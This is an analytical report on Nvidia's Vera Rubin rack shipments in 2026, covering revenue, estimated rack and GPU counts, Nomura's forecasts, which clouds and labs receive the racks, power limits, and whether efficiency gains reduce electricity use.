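Nvidia began producing parts for Vera Rubin in the spring of 2026 and shipped the first racks for revenue in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. That was on schedule. Kerravala reports that large cloud companies needed about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, half as long as they had needed for Blackwell. A simpler design helped. Nvidia removed the cables and hoses from the trays that hold the GPUs, and says this cuts tray assembly from nearly two hours to five minutes.

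On 17 November, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October, the first full quarter of Vera Rubin shipments. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) attributes about $20 billion of the company's revenue to Vera Rubin, close to what Nvidia's August forecast implied. Vera Rubin's share of data-centre revenue was slightly below the 20% Nvidia had predicted because Nvidia's other data-centre products sold better than expected.

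Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia gave neither the number of racks nor their average price. At $7.8 million each, $20 billion would pay for about 2,600 racks, or 185,000 GPUs. The true number could be higher, because other companies supply some of each rack's parts and Nvidia wouldn't receive the full price. It could also be lower if the $20 billion includes CPU racks and networking equipment.

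By December, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that Buck gave this figure at a conference in Washington on 1 December. It is consistent with the revenue, because 2,600 racks in just under three months is about 900 a month. A thousand racks contain 72,000 GPUs, about the number in 62 PODs. The racks need 576,000 stacks of HBM4 memory, eight for each GPU, and about 250 MW at their highest power setting. A year of shipments at this rate would require 3 GW of new power capacity.

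Even so, production seems to be behind earlier expectations. EconoTimes reports that the investment bank Nomura has cut its 2026 estimate for Rubin and its successor, Rubin Ultra, from 2.02 million units to 1.63 million. Nomura blames low HBM4 memory yields, a shortage of advanced packaging capacity at the chipmaker TSMC, and difficulty cooling such dense racks. It expects some deliveries to move from late 2026 to early 2027, so the cut reflects a delay rather than weaker demand.

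Nomura's total of 1.63 million is much higher than Buck's implies. If Nvidia shipped 2,600 racks by late October and somewhat more than 1,000 a month afterwards, about 5,000 racks will have left its suppliers by the end of the year. They contain 360,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of Nomura's total. Nomura may be counting chips as they leave the packaging plant, months before they reach a customer in a finished rack. It may also be counting the two large dies in each GPU separately, as Nvidia did for a while, and some chips go into smaller servers. The rack figures are the better guide to how much computing power is available in 2026.

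Nomura also estimates that customers will receive 60,000 NVL72 racks of all kinds in 2026, slightly fewer than it had forecast. Most of these must be Blackwell racks, because 60,000 Vera Rubin racks would contain 4.3 million GPUs. Nomura raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 racks to 75,000, and its total for the two years is now about 5% higher.

### Who has the racks

Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius by mid-November, according to Blackwood. Philpot's list of clouds that planned to offer them also includes Amazon, Lambda and Nscale. He names Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Perplexity, Runway and xAI as adopters among AI developers. That list dates from Nvidia's spring announcements, so it reflects plans rather than deliveries.

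Most developers will reach the racks through a cloud company. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of Nvidia's November earnings call, quotes the company's estimate that the main frontier laboratories will account for about 15% of its data-centre revenue this year. They probably use a larger share of the computing, because they also rent from cloud companies. Nvidia said some laboratories had begun building their own data centres, which contributed to its growth in the quarter.

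Access to power affects which customers Nvidia supplies first. On the same call, Nvidia said it charges all customers on the same terms and allocates supply according to whether they have the money and a finished site. A developer with spare megawatts therefore has an advantage over one that offers to pay more. 박 reports that Nvidia also plans to shorten construction by working with Foxconn on containers that each hold seven Vera Rubin racks and their cooling equipment and draw about 1.6 MW at full power. Nvidia says installation on a prepared site could take as little as 14 days instead of about six months.

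Export controls are another constraint. EconoTimes reports that in late November Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, as the US government tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips.

Supply in 2027 may depend heavily on SpaceX. Nomura links its higher forecast to the company, which plans to go from 3 GW to more than 13 GW during the year. At 250 kW per rack, including cooling, the added 10 GW could power 40,000 racks, or 53% of the 75,000 in Nomura's forecast. Nomura expects SpaceX and the newer, AI-focused cloud companies together to take 55–60% of Nvidia's racks. SpaceX's plan would use nearly all of that share, so SpaceX may build more slowly than planned or fill part of the capacity with other hardware. Rubin Ultra racks, which need more power, would also reduce the number of racks needed.

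### Whether efficiency saves electricity

Based on the DeepSeek R1 tests, Vera Rubin produces an estimated 1.8 to 3.6 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack running current software. If demand for tokens stayed the same, an operator could replace 100 MW of GB200 racks with 28 to 56 MW of Vera Rubin racks.

Operators show little sign of doing this and are adding new racks alongside the old ones. An operator that wanted to save power would switch off its least efficient chips first, but Nvidia said in November that its large cloud customers were all using every Nvidia GPU they had. Some customers renewed contracts for Hopper chips, which are two generations older than Rubin, at up to twice the original price.

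Demand has also grown faster than efficiency. Nvidia said that token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May, so buyers who kept their spending constant would use about 2.5 times as many tokens. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, weekly use grew 3.5-fold in three months and 35-fold in a year. Rubin can't have caused most of this, because the racks only started shipping in August, and better models and the spread of agents also contributed. OpenRouter is a small and unusually fast-growing part of the market, and Nvidia has an interest in showing that demand is strong. Even so, a 35-fold rise in use is much larger than a gain of two to four times in tokens per megawatt.

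In the short run, AI's electricity use depends more on the supply of power and racks than on chip efficiency. An operator with a 100 MW connection will probably use all of it however efficient its racks are, and more efficient racks let it sell more tokens. MaxLPS can even raise consumption, because a site that reserved a gigawatt but drew 600 MW will draw more once the operator uses the spare capacity for additional GPUs. Nvidia also offers software that lowers a site's demand when the grid is under strain, and says this flexibility can help a site win approval for more megawatts.

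Total power use would fall only if demand for tokens grew more slowly than efficiency, and operators then retired old racks or left new sites empty. SpaceX, one of the largest buyers, plans to quadruple its capacity in a year, which suggests it doesn't expect that soon.
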